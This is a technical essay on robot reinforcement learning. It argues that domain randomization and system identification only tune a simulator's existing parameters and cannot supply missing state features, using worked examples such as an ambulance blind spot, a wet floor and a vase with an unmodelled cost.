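# Why domain randomization and system identification do not repair missing state features

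## Simulators, state features and the reality gap

Engineers train many robots and self-driving systems in simulators, which are computer models of the world where a crash does no damage and thousands of copies of a machine can practise at once. Because a simulator never matches the real world exactly, engineers use two standard techniques to deal with the mismatch. Domain randomization varies the simulator's settings during training so that the system learns to handle many slightly different worlds. System identification compares the simulator with recordings of the real machine and tunes the settings until the two agree. Both techniques adjust settings the simulator already has, so neither adds an important feature that the simulator leaves out.

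*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a driving simulator that teaches a car to drive, turn and stop, but contains no emergency vehicles. When the car later meets a real ambulance, it drives on instead of pulling over, because its training never separated ambulances from other large white vehicles. The journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), includes a drawing in which an ambulance and a big white car share a single entry in the car's description of the world. The example is a thought experiment, meant to show that a car that cannot tell the two situations apart cannot learn the right action for each, however long it practises in the simulator.

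### The task in formal terms

The car in this example learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. A state describes the situation at one moment using variables called state features, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. An action is something the car can do, such as braking. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The reward is a number for each step, such as a small gain for progress or a large loss for a collision. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what comes next. Removing a relevant feature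 from the state can break this property.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

A simulator is a program that computes transitions and rewards for an artificial version of the task. Its parameters, written together as ξ, are the numbers it exposes that stay fixed during an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), such as the friction coefficient of the road or the mass of the car. Giving ξ every allowed value produces a family of simulated worlds, some with slippery roads, some with heavy cars. Whether the vehicle ahead is an ambulance seems to be a state feature because it describes the current moment, but the distinction between features and parameters is less simple than this example suggests.

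Researchers use "reality gap" in two senses. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and call the resulting loss of performance the "performance gap". Da and colleagues define the reality gap as that loss, measured as the policy's score in the simulator minus its score in the real world. The second sense suits a discussion of failures better, because a simulator can be wrong in many details that never affect what the policy does. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that successful transfer does not require an exact copy of reality.

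Their list of causes includes motors that respond late, batteries whose voltage sags under load, depth cameras with patterned noise, and simulated pedestrians who follow predefined paths. They list wrong parameter values separately from decisions about what to model at all. Leaving ambulances out of a simulator is a decision of the second kind.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy across many members of the simulator family. The training program repeatedly draws a random value of ξ and searches for the policy with the highest average reward over all the draws. Practitioners hope that a policy that performs well across many simulators will also perform well in the real world.

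Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) reported an early success with domain randomization in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. For training, they used crude simulated images with random colours, gradients and checker patterns on every surface, and varied the lights, camera position and clutter. Because the target's colour and texture were random, the network could identify it only by size and shape. On 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric shapes on a real table, it located the objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, accurately enough for a robot arm to grasp them among clutter. In most cases it did as well without earlier training on real photographs. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a reality gap of roughly a centimetre remained.

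Domain randomization appealed to researchers partly because it saved work. Tobin and colleagues regarded system identification as slow and error-prone, and their method needed no real training data and no careful matching of textures or lighting. Aljalbout and colleagues now count domain randomization among the most widely used methods for transfer, and it has played a part in dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. *M3imic* (2026), a whole-body controller for imitating motions, uses a typical set of variations. During training, the friction coefficient ranges from 0.1 to 1.6, and the mass of the robot's base ranges from 0.8 kg below its nominal value to 1.2 kg above. The robot's centre of mass and default joint angles also vary.

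### System identification

System identification instead looks for the parameter values, or a distribution over them, that best reproduce recorded real behaviour. Engineers send commands to the real machine, record its motion, run the same commands in the simulator, and adjust the parameters ξ until the simulated motion matches the recorded motion.

The technique is older than learned robot control. *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) traces it to work by Atkeson and colleagues, who estimated the inertia of a robot arm's links and load by regression. The paper also describes an early success in reinforcement learning, in which researchers used system identification to make a simulator more faithful and trained controllers in it that worked on the real Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Another early method, SimOpt, fitted a distribution over parameters instead of a single best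 value. According to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), SimOpt ran the current policy on the real robot, shifted the distribution until simulated runs resembled the real ones, retrained the policy, and repeated. The resulting policies opened a real drawer and put a swinging peg into a hole.

Parallel simulation has since made the fitting much faster. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a procedure for legged robots. Engineers fix the robot's base so that its legs move freely in the air, record the joint motions, and replay the commands in 4,096 simulated copies with different parameter values. An evolutionary search then reduces the average squared error in joint position. Each joint has four unknowns (inertia, two kinds of friction and an offset), and one command delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with twelve joints has 49 numbers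 to fit. *SimVLA* (2026), a system for mobile manipulation, also runs 4,096 simulations at once, which cuts calibration from hours to minutes. It accepts a candidate simulator only if the errors in hand position, hand rotation and joint angle all stay below set limits throughout the motion.

Engineers often combine system identification with domain randomization. The Physical Intelligence Team recommends calibrating first, then randomizing over the uncertainty the measurements leave. The fitted distribution supplies the central values and a sensible spread around them, which matters because very wide ranges tend to produce overcautious policies.

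### State aliasing and blind spots

In the ambulance case, two situations that need different actions look identical to the agent (the system that chooses the actions). This is state aliasing, often called "perceptual aliasing" in the literature. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) traces the topic to papers by Chrisman in 1992 and McCallum in 1994, so the problem is much older than modern simulation training.

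Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the problem of missing state features with an office robot on its way to a printer. When the robot leaves the office, it is likely to reach one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. A fixed rule that reacts only to the present view must choose the same move in both places, which is wrong in one of them. Because the robot can repeat that mistake forever, any such rule takes an infinite number of steps on average to reach the printer. Searching longer for a better rule of this kind cannot help, since none exists.

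Ramakrishnan and colleagues turned the idea into a definition in 2018. Let s be a state in the simulator and π(s) the action that the trained policy takes there. Several real states r may correspond to the same s. A function A(r, a) equals 0 if action a is acceptable in the real state r, and 1 if it is unacceptable. Then s is a blind spot, written B(s) = 1, if

there is at least one real state r corresponding to s for which A(r, π(s)) = 1.

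For the car, s is "large white vehicle nearby", and π(s) is "drive on". The real states behind s include one with a van, where driving on is acceptable, and one with an ambulance, where it is not. One unacceptable case is enough to meet the definition, regardless of how often it occurs.

A single report of an unacceptable action therefore proves that s is a blind spot, but no number of reports of acceptable actions proves that it isn't, because the next vehicle may be the ambulance. The set of blind spots also depends on the standard for "acceptable". In the experiments, an action counted as acceptable if its long-run value was close enough to that of the best action. A strict judge, who accepted only the best action, therefore found more blind spots than a lenient one.

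The experiments used two simple video games. In the second, a version of Flappy Bird, a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. The agent's state held five numbers: the heights of the two pipes and of the bird, the bird's speed, and the distance to the pipe. The training version rewarded flying high. In the version that stood in for the real world, some pipes were copper, and low copper pipes caused heavy winds that made flying high dangerous. None of the five numbers indicated what a pipe was made of.

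The study used feedback from an oracle, an adviser who sees the true state, to learn a map of the agent's probable blind spots, and the agent asked for help wherever the map marked one. It did not try to improve the agent's policy, because when two states look alike to the agent but need opposite actions, changing the policy only moves the error from one to the other. With a strict judge, an agent that never asked for help scored −318.77 and one that always asked scored 12.69. An agent whose map came from corrections to its own flying asked 21% of the time and scored −147.21, about halfway between the two.

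The agent's score depended a good deal on the source of the feedback. With a lenient judge and one map built from expert demonstrations, the agent scored −373.46, worse than if it had never asked. The expert had stayed safe by flying low from the start, so the feedback contained little about the dangerous states the agent would reach.

Such a map also depends on the stated assumption that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. If the car cannot tell large white vehicles apart, the best available map flags all of them, and the car requests help whenever it encounters one.

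### Where the claim comes from

The claim that robust training cannot repair a missing feature goes back to the introduction of the 2020 paper, where Ramakrishnan and colleagues reviewed earlier efforts at safe transfer: more realistic simulators, training in perturbed environments (for example, Tobin and colleagues), cautious exploration and human feedback. They wrote that many of these methods improve transfer but assume that "the agent's representation is sufficient for learning and acting". Their related-work section makes a similar point, and the 2018 paper had already listed Tobin and colleagues among researchers who do not reason explicitly about a mismatch in state representation.

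This was an observation about the literature, and no experiment in either paper tested it. The baselines were two simpler ways of handling noisy labels, plus agents that always or never asked for help. Neither game included an agent trained with domain randomization. The passage in the introduction does not mention system identification by name, and the remark covers it only as one way of making a simulator more realistic. The claim therefore rests on the aliasing argument and a reading of other people's work, and it needs separate testing.

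Recent reviews give that reading some support. Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for transfer begins with a simulation "that represents all variables relevant" to the application and adds randomization only at a later step. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in a survey also called *Physical AI*, write that randomizing parameters over either a narrow or a broad range does not cover contact or execution effects that the simulator does not model.

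However, Aljalbout and colleagues also write that domain randomization can reduce all kinds of reality gap, and *M3imic* lists robustness to "unmodeled contacts" among the benefits of randomizing friction, masses and sensor noise. Tobin and colleagues had proposed that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may appear to the network as one more variation. This is plausible for friction or lighting, but it is harder to see how any combination of friction and lighting settings would produce a vehicle that drivers should pull over for.

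The two games also simplify the problem in a way that favours the claim. Their agents received exactly the simulator's state variables, so they had no information about the pipe's material. A real car has cameras, which may well pick up the flashing lights and markings that distinguish an ambulance from a van. If they do, the car's inputs differ between the two situations, and it fails because training never attached any consequence to that difference.

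## How a missing feature differs from a wrong parameter

A simulator that sets floor friction at 0.6 when the real value is 0.4 has a wrong parameter, which can be corrected by changing the number. If a simulator leaves out emergency vehicles, it is missing a feature and has no parameter for them to correct. Many reported failures are harder to classify than these examples, so we need an exact definition.

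*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) studies simulators that describe the world more coarsely than the robot's real state does. A function φ maps each real state to the simulator state that represents it. Because φ may group real states into a few classes or drop some of their variables, several real states can map to the same simulator state. Deng, Li and Hanna contrast this with "parametric mismatch", where the simulator and the world have roughly the same structure and differ only in their parameter values. They write that most work on transfer assumes parametric mismatch, explicitly or implicitly.

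The paper's example is the NAO, a small two-legged robot whose real state has 30 dimensions, including its joint configuration. A simple simulator treats it as a point on a plane, with two numbers for position and two for velocity. A NAO with a stable stance and one that is unsteady after a sharp change of direction can have the same four numbers. φ then maps both to the same simulator state, even though the first can keep walking and the second has to recover its balance.

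Ramakrishnan and colleagues' function A, which marks an action as acceptable or unacceptable in a real state, supplies the rest of the definition. A real-world variable f is a missing feature if there are two real states, r₁ and r₂, such that

- r₁ and r₂ differ in f, but φ(r₁) = φ(r₂) in every member of the simulator family, and
- no single action is acceptable in both.

A wrong parameter is a number whose present value causes trouble and for which some other allowed value would not.

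The second condition covers the most obvious harm but not all of it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) reviews when a planner can safely treat several states as one. Merging states is safe if they share both the best action and its value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Sharing only the best action is not enough. Suppose a junction leads to a short corridor and a long one, and the simulator merges the two corridors into one state. The robot should roll forward in either corridor, so the merger does no harm there. At the junction, however, both turns now lead to the same state, so the robot has no reason to prefer the short corridor. A feature also counts as missing if omitting it spoils an earlier choice in this way.

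Most simulators omit the colour of the corridor walls, but this counts as a missing feature only if the robot needs information that the colour provides.

### Why merged states lose the Markov property

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example to show how merging states affects the mathematics. In a deterministic environment, an agent starts in state 1 and chooses action a, which leads to state 2a, or action b, which leads to state 2b. If it then chooses a, it moves from 2a to state 3 with reward 0, but from 2b to state 4 with reward 1.

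If we merge 2a and 2b into a single state 2, the effect of action a there depends on the previous action. It leads to state 3 with probability 1 if the agent arrived by a, and with probability 0 if the agent arrived by b. The current state and action therefore no longer determine the probabilities of the next state or the expected reward.

The unsteady NAO has the same problem. Its four numbers do not reveal the recent sharp turn, but the turn affects what the robot will do next. In symbols, where s is the simulator's version of the state and a the action,

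Pr(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ≠ Pr(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁).

Averaging the two behaviours of the merged state requires weights, and Vereecken and colleagues show that many choices of weights produce a valid model, each only an approximation of the original. For the NAO, natural weights would be how often the robot arrives steady and how often unsteady, but those frequencies change with the way it walks. There is therefore no single right transition probability to match, which is why Deng and colleagues call the usual aim of correcting a simulator, matching its transitions to real ones, ill-defined here. According to *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), fixed weights must be replaced by a belief, based on the agent's whole history, about which underlying state it is in.

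A wrong parameter changes how the system moves from one state to the next, but unlike a missing feature, it leaves the next state dependent only on the present state and action. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a training set-up with domain randomization. The property holds for any fixed value of ξ, provided that the state includes the controller's internal memory as well as the machine's condition.

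### The wet floor

A worked example makes the distinction easier to follow through the theory and experiments. A wheeled robot moves at 5 m/s along a level corridor towards a line where it must stop. If it brakes as hard as the floor allows, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². On the dry floor μ is 0.6 and the robot stops in 2.1 m. On a wet patch μ is 0.1 and it needs 12.7 m.

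When the robot is 13 m before the line, it must brake almost at once if the rest of the way is wet. If the floor is dry, braking at once stops it nearly 11 m short. The two situations need different actions, and they look different in the robot's camera images because the wet patch shines.

Shine is a realistic cue. *Material Recognition CNNs and Hierarchical Planning for Biped Robot Locomotion* (2017) cites evidence that people judge friction by texture, shine and signs of water, and adapt their walk before they touch slippery ground. In *Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots* (2024), a robot estimated the friction of surfaces such as wood, cardboard and grass by sight. The estimates were not very precise, but they were good enough for the robot to adjust its speed on slippery ground. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) discusses methods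 that use a second cue, the difference between wheel speed and body speed, to infer traction. That difference appears only once the wheels are on the slippery part, which may be too late for a robot that needs 12.7 m to brake.

The simulator in the example draws one friction value per episode from a range that includes both 0.1 and 0.6. It also varies the floor's look from matt to glossy, but independently of the friction, so a glossy floor is no more likely to be slippery than a matt one.

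Both friction values and both appearances are within the randomized ranges. The missing feature is wetness, which causes both the shine and the low friction in the real corridor. No simulator in the family has a dry stretch followed by a wet patch, and across the family, shine carries no information about friction. The Shanghai team's *Physical AI* warns against this kind of design and says that dependencies between randomized quantities should be explicit, since a material's appearance and its friction are linked. An engineer who follows that advice can make glossy floors slippery, but must first know about the link and write it into the simulator. The engineer has then added a feature, and randomization only varies it.

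### Hard cases

**A parameter that exists but never varies.** If the simulator exposes friction and the engineers leave it at 0.6 throughout training, a failure on a uniformly slippery floor comes from a wrong parameter, because another value the simulator accepts would have fixed it. This is true even if that value lies outside the range used in training. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) gives an example. The true mass in its test system was 2.0, but the randomization range, centred on the first estimate, ran only from 0.5 to 1.5, so no training world had the true mass. A wider range would have included it, though the paper notes that, viewed in isolation, this can look like an inability to cover reality.

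Suppose a driving simulator has an ambulance in its library, but no training scenario uses it. If a setting controls how many ambulances are on the road, the family already includes worlds with ambulances, and the fault is in the choice of scenarios. *Physical AI* calls this a "distribution gap" and recommends collecting or generating the situations that training failed to cover. But if the library's ambulance is just a van with different paint, and blocking it carries no penalty, adding more ambulances will give the car no reason to pull over, because the simulator still lacks the duty to give way.

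A delay can be a wrong parameter or a missing feature, depending on the simulator. If the simulator has a delay setting that is set to zero, someone can raise it. If it carries out every command instantly and has no such setting, the delay is a missing feature. Adding it also enlarges the state, because commands that the robot has sent but not yet carried out now affect what happens next. The literature seems to disagree about delays, but the two views fit different simulators. Liu's lecture notes, *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, list delay among the parameters a simulator may get wrong, and Aljalbout and colleagues include latency among the quantities that engineers commonly identify from real data. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* instead groups latency with backlash and unmodelled friction, as errors that fitting masses and lengths cannot remove.

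Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a walking policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot. They used both standard remedies, identifying the robot's dynamics from data and varying its payload between 0 and 5 kg in training. With a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, the real robot shut down after 19 minutes because a motor had overheated. The load was within the training range, and the robot could walk with it. The missing feature was motor temperature, and because nothing in the simulator's dynamics stopped a hot motor, no payload or friction value could have produced the shutdown. Their repaired policy walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran down.

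Friction is a parameter in most simulators, but on real floors it changes. Strictly speaking, a simulator with one friction value per episode lacks a state feature, the friction at the current place and time. How much this matters varies a good deal. *DADP* (2026) tested a policy that estimates the current conditions from recent history. The policy was trained on a simulated walker with friction fixed in each episode, then tested with friction that changed during the episode. It scored about 4,100 with constant friction and between 4,105 and 4,348 when friction rose, fell or took a new random value every 50 steps. The score fell, by 8% to 3,772, only when friction jumped back and forth between two extremes.

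That is evidence that not every such simplification is fatal. The walker could notice a change after it happened and still adjust in time. The robot 13 m from its line cannot, because it has to act before its wheels reach the water. A changing constant therefore counts as a missing feature only where the change calls for a different action, and it does the most damage where the robot must act before the change happens.

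Engineers can also change the constant during a training episode. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that redrawing a few parameters about every half second was much more effective than redrawing them once per episode. The paper suggests that this kept the policy from relying on the simulator's friction model, which was simpler than friction in the robot's real joints. *Physical AI* recommends redrawing each quantity as often as it really varies, such as an object's mass once per episode and sensor noise at every reading.

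### Is every parameter just a hidden state variable?

A critic could reject this distinction. Friction is a fact about the world that a robot cannot observe directly, and so is the presence of an ambulance for a car that cannot recognize one. Calling friction a parameter and the ambulance's presence a state feature may only reflect how someone wrote the software.

The mathematics partly supports the critic. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) study families of related tasks, such as swinging bats of different lengths or handling cups with different amounts of liquid. They agree that the unknown parameters can be treated as hidden state, but they add two assumptions. Each task is an ordinary Markov decision process once the parameter values are known, and those values stay fixed for the whole task, as a bat's length does during a swing, so the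 hidden state "has no dynamics". *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by letting the hidden parameter change during an episode.

Whether something is a parameter or a state feature therefore depends on the simulator family. One company's simulator may treat rain as a setting while another's has no rain at all. The same accident in the rain could then be due to a wrong parameter for the first company and a missing feature for the second, so anyone diagnosing a failure has to say which simulator they mean.

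Once the family of simulators is fixed, the distinction between a missing feature and a wrong parameter is fairly firm. An engineer can always turn a missing feature into a parameter by writing new code, for example a switch that puts ambulances on the road along with a penalty for blocking them. Domain randomization can then vary the switch, and system identification can estimate how often it should be on, but the repair comes from the new code, which neither method could have added. *IDEA* (2026), a study of transfer for groups of robots, similarly explains that randomization gave weak results in its own tests because the method can vary only the physical variables that the simulator already defines.

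If a missing feature is defined as something that no parameter setting can represent, then it is nearly a tautology that adjusting parameters cannot represent it. The claim becomes informative only when we also ask two questions that definitions cannot settle, namely how many real failures are of this kind and how fully a policy can compensate for the missing feature by other means.

### Three places where a feature can be absent

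A feature can be missing from the simulator's state, the agent's observation or the reward. The ambulance is missing from the state because nothing in the simulated world corresponds to it. Wetness is also missing from the state, although shine, its visible sign, appears in the camera image.

The problem is milder when the simulator models a feature but the policy doesn't observe it. Suppose a simulator includes wet patches with the right shine and friction, but the policy receives only wheel speeds. The policy can't distinguish wet surfaces from dry ones until it brakes, which is a case of state aliasing. Because the simulator already represents everything that matters, adding a camera image to the policy's inputs and retraining may be enough.

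A repair does not have to change all three of the simulator, the policy's inputs and the reward. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot of the snowman from Disney's films. The robot's heavy head sits on a slim neck with small motors under a costume, and the neck often overheated in early experiments. The team added a model of motor temperature to the simulator, gave the temperatures to the policy as inputs, and penalized motion that threatened to push them past a limit. Ségas and colleagues changed only the reward, so their policy never receives a temperature. During training, a thermal model fitted to the real robot uses recent torques and joint speeds to predict how hot each motor would become if the robot kept walking that way. The reward is reduced if the hottest motor would be too hot.

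### Features that change only what outcomes are worth

The argument against both remedies is strongest when the missing feature affects the reward. Suppose a light vase stands in the path of a cleaning robot crossing a living room. If the robot hits the vase, it will break and the owner will care a great deal, but the robot's motion will not change measurably. The simulator includes the room and the robot, but no vase and no penalty for breaking one.

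Write x for everything the simulator represents and v for the condition of the vase. By assumption, the vase has no effect on the robot's motion, so for some parameter value ξ the simulator predicts that motion perfectly:

P(x′ | x, v, a) = P_ξ(x′ | x, a).

The real reward is the simulator's reward, R(x, a), minus a penalty c when the vase breaks. Two homes could be identical except that the vase is worthless in one (c = 0) and an heirloom in the other (c = 1,000).

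Domain randomization averages a simulated reward that contains R but not c, so it yields the same policy for both homes whatever range the engineers choose. If the shortest route passes through the vase, that policy is right for the first home but wrong for the second.

System identification has no information about c either. The same robot with the same policy produces the same recordings with the same probability in both homes, so the best-fitting ξ is also the same. Longer recordings only make the estimate of ξ more precise, and the simulator already predicts the motion without error. Film of the vase would show it falling and breaking in both homes, and an engineer could use it to simulate falling vases, but it would not show the cost of the breakage. Combining the two methods doesn't help, because both use only ξ, R and the recorded motion, none of which depends on c.

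Randomization might protect the vase by accident. A policy trained with large position errors may keep well away from furniture, and so miss a vase that stands next to the sofa. But that policy would make the same detour around a worthless vase, and it would roll straight through an heirloom in the middle of the floor.

The argument depends on what the engineers record. If the owner rated each run, the ratings would differ between the two homes, and a program could learn the penalty from them. The ratings would add information about value that trajectory fitting does not use. Randomizing the reward weights would not be enough, because it can only change the weights of terms that somebody has already written.

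Other work also separates reward from motion. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris let the dynamics vary across their family of tasks but assume one reward function for all of them. In *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), a compressed state is Markov only if it predicts both the expected reward and the next compressed state. The simulator without a vase fails the reward requirement but meets the other. *Physical AI* describes a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The recommended remedy is to redefine success and relabel the data.

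Motor heat is close to being a feature of this kind. According to Ségas and colleagues, an extra 10 W of heating raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees eventually. Training episodes last a few seconds, so a gait that will overheat the motor can score as well as one that won't, unless the reward accounts for future heating.

### A test for sorting failures

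A failure comes from a wrong parameter if some allowed parameter setting would have removed it. Otherwise, the simulator lacked a feature.

A parameter setting removes the error only if the resulting policy acts acceptably in both of the situations that the simulator merges. Suppose the engineers of the braking robot fix friction at 0.1 in every episode. The robot then learns to brake 12.7 m before every line and never overshoots again, but it also moves too slowly along dry corridors. This setting does not remove the error, because it only moves it from the wet floor to the dry one.

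Nobody can test every parameter setting, so deciding whether a feature is missing or a parameter is wrong requires indirect evidence. Three kinds of evidence are good enough to support the conclusion that a feature was missing.

Failed tuning is good evidence of a missing feature only if the tuning was done well. Even with no feature missing, domain randomization will fail if its mass range stops at 1.5 when the true mass is 2.0, and system identification will fail if the data are uninformative. *Physical AI* points out, for example, that a grasp that never slips reveals little about sliding friction. It recommends testing a fitted simulator at speeds, loads and contact points outside the data used for fitting. An error that calibration cannot remove there is likely to be structural. *Physical AI* also notes that no parameter value will repair a model that leaves out a twisting cable or a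 soft gripper pad.

The second piece of evidence is that the successful repair added a variable. For Olaf's neck, the researchers added temperature to the simulator, the inputs and the reward. This alone does not rule out that a simpler change, such as a heavier penalty on torque, would have worked as well. The evidence is stronger when researchers also report that a tuned policy failed, as Ségas and colleagues do.

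The third is that investigators found the system had no category for a certain kind of object or behaviour. This matters most for accidents on public roads, where outsiders can't rerun the training. Such a finding is direct evidence of a missing feature, though the feature may be missing from the car's perception software and not from its simulator.

Without any of this evidence, we cannot tell whether a failure came from a missing feature or a wrong parameter, even if one explanation sounds more natural. For example, a robot that slides on a wet floor may have been trained in a simulator with no wet patches, or in one whose friction range went no lower than 0.3.

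## What domain randomization can and cannot teach

If a robot slides on a wet floor because its simulator's friction range was too narrow, widening the range will probably fix the problem. If the simulator had no wet patches, a wider range may still make the robot more careful, but it will not teach the robot to brake when its camera shows water ahead.

### The training objective

Let μ be the distribution from which the training program draws the parameters ξ, and let J(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π in the simulated world with those parameters. Domain randomization looks for

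π_DR = the policy π that maximizes E_{ξ∼μ}[ J(π, ξ) ],

where E stands for the average over all the draws. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, state the objective in essentially this form. The real world appears nowhere in it. Training reinforces a behaviour only if that behaviour earns reward in simulated worlds that μ can produce. Because the objective is an average, a policy that does very badly in one world out of a thousand can still come out on top.

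### One hidden world per episode

Theorists describe this kind of training as a latent Markov decision process. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a process in which each episode takes place in a single world, drawn at random at the start from a set of M possible worlds. The agent observes the states it passes through, but not which world it is in.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy needs only the present state, but here the past matters too. If a robot brakes and slows sharply, it can infer that the floor has good grip and use that information for the rest of the episode. The best policy is therefore generally history-dependent, meaning that it acts on past observations and actions as well as the present observation. Engineers approximate it with a neural network that has memory.

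Finding such a policy can be very hard. Kwon and colleagues proved that in the worst case an agent needs on the order of (SA)^M episodes to get close to the best policy, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and M the number of worlds. With ten states and two actions, that is about 3 million episodes for five worlds and about 10 trillion for ten. They also show that the number becomes manageable under extra conditions, chiefly that the worlds differ enough for the agent to tell them apart.

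### When the trained policy is nearly the best one

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, set the difficulty of learning aside. They assume that training has found the exact maximizer π_DR and ask how well it does in the real world. Their measure is

Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real),

the score of the best possible policy for the real world minus the score of the trained policy there. This compares two policies in one world, whereas the reality gap compares one policy in two worlds.

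Their guarantees rest on these premises:

- The real world is a member of the simulator family. This is realizability.
- All members have the same states and actions, and the agent observes the state in full. They also have the same reward function, though the paper notes that the results extend easily to rewards that depend on the parameters.
- Mistakes are recoverable. In every member, an agent that acts well can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.
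- The world does not change during an episode, and training draws all members with equal probability.

Suppose an episode has H steps. If the family is finite and any two worlds differ clearly in at least one state and action, the gap grows no faster than log³H. For a finite family without that separation, the bound is of order D√(M³H log(MH)), which is √H up to a logarithmic factor. The bound is also √H up to logarithmic factors for infinite families, such as a continuous range of friction values, provided that the trained policy scores similarly in worlds close to the real one and that training draws such worlds with positive probability.

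When the gap is of order √H, making an episode four times as long only doubles the total loss, so the loss per step halves. Chen and colleagues also show that no policy can guarantee a smaller order of loss without separation, because for any policy there is a family and a choice of real world in which it loses at least order √H.

The proof shows what realizability does. If a simple policy that first works out which world it is in and then acts optimally has a gap of at most C in each of the M worlds, its gaps add up to at most MC. π_DR has the highest average score, so its gaps cannot add up to more than that. Since no gap is negative, π_DR loses at most MC in any single world. The guarantee covers only the M worlds on the list.

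Whether the agent can recover from a mistake matters just as much. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts by choosing one of M options and cannot undo its choice. In each world, one option leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and the others give no reward. Nothing at the start reveals the right option, so the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/M. With ten options and an episode of 1,000 steps, it loses about 900 points on average. The gap here grows in proportion to the episode length H, which is the fastest it can grow.

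### The premises that a missing feature breaks

A missing feature breaks realizability almost by definition. If the simulator merges a steady robot with an unsteady one, the real transitions depend on something outside the simulator's state, and no member of the family has transitions that do. The vase example breaks the shared reward premise, because no member contains the penalty for breaking the vase. The ambulance breaks both premises if the other traffic reacts to it. A corridor that turns wet halfway along also violates the rule of one world per episode.

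Even if the simulator had every feature, the theory would guarantee little about failures the robot can't recover from. A robot can roll back after overshooting a line in an empty corridor, but not after overshooting at the top of a staircase. Many of the failures that people worry about most are irreversible.

None of this proves that a policy trained without the feature will fail. A theorem's conclusion may still be true when its premises do not hold, and many robots work well in environments that their simulators do not include. The case against randomization therefore needs a separate argument.

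### Why training gives no reason to use the cue

In the wet-floor example, the simulator varies the floor's gloss and friction independently. Let z be the gloss and x be everything else the robot observes. The argument has five steps.

1. In every member of the family, the next x and the reward depend on the present x, the action and ξ, but not on z.
2. The simulator draws z independently of the friction, so z also contains no clue about which world the robot is in.
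3. Take any policy that responds to the gloss. Build a copy that disregards the gloss in the camera image, draws an imaginary gloss at random in the way the simulator does, and then does whatever the original policy would have done with that gloss.
4. In every member of the family, the original and the copy produce the same motions and rewards with the same probabilities, so they have the same average score.
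5. The copy is a random mixture of policies that ignore gloss altogether, one for each imaginary gloss. A mixture cannot score above its best ingredient, so at least one policy that ignores gloss does as well as the original.

So no policy that uses the shine can beat the best policy that ignores it. This holds for every choice of μ, with or without memory, and however long the policy is trained.

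Step 2 is easy to overlook. The argument applies only if the cue is uninformative in every respect, as it is when engineers randomize each quantity separately. If the simulator's library happens to pair glossy textures with low friction, shine predicts slipping in training, and a policy that uses it can score higher.

It also shows only that no policy does better than one that ignores the cue. The trained policy's response to the cue depends on whether the cue appeared in training.

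**The cue never appears in training.** Suppose all the simulated floors are matt. Two policies that agree on matt floors but do opposite things on glossy ones then get the same score, so the objective doesn't determine how the robot behaves on glossy floors. Its behaviour on a real wet floor depends on how its network extrapolates, and may be sensible or odd.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make the same point about imitation learning, in which a program copies recorded expert behaviour. If the expert's states in testing do not overlap with those in training, even infinite training data cannot determine the right actions. Their agent follows one policy that fits the training data, compares it at each step with a few others that fit equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. Choosing the comparison policies requires recordings of the expert in the new environment,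 but these need not include the expert's actions.

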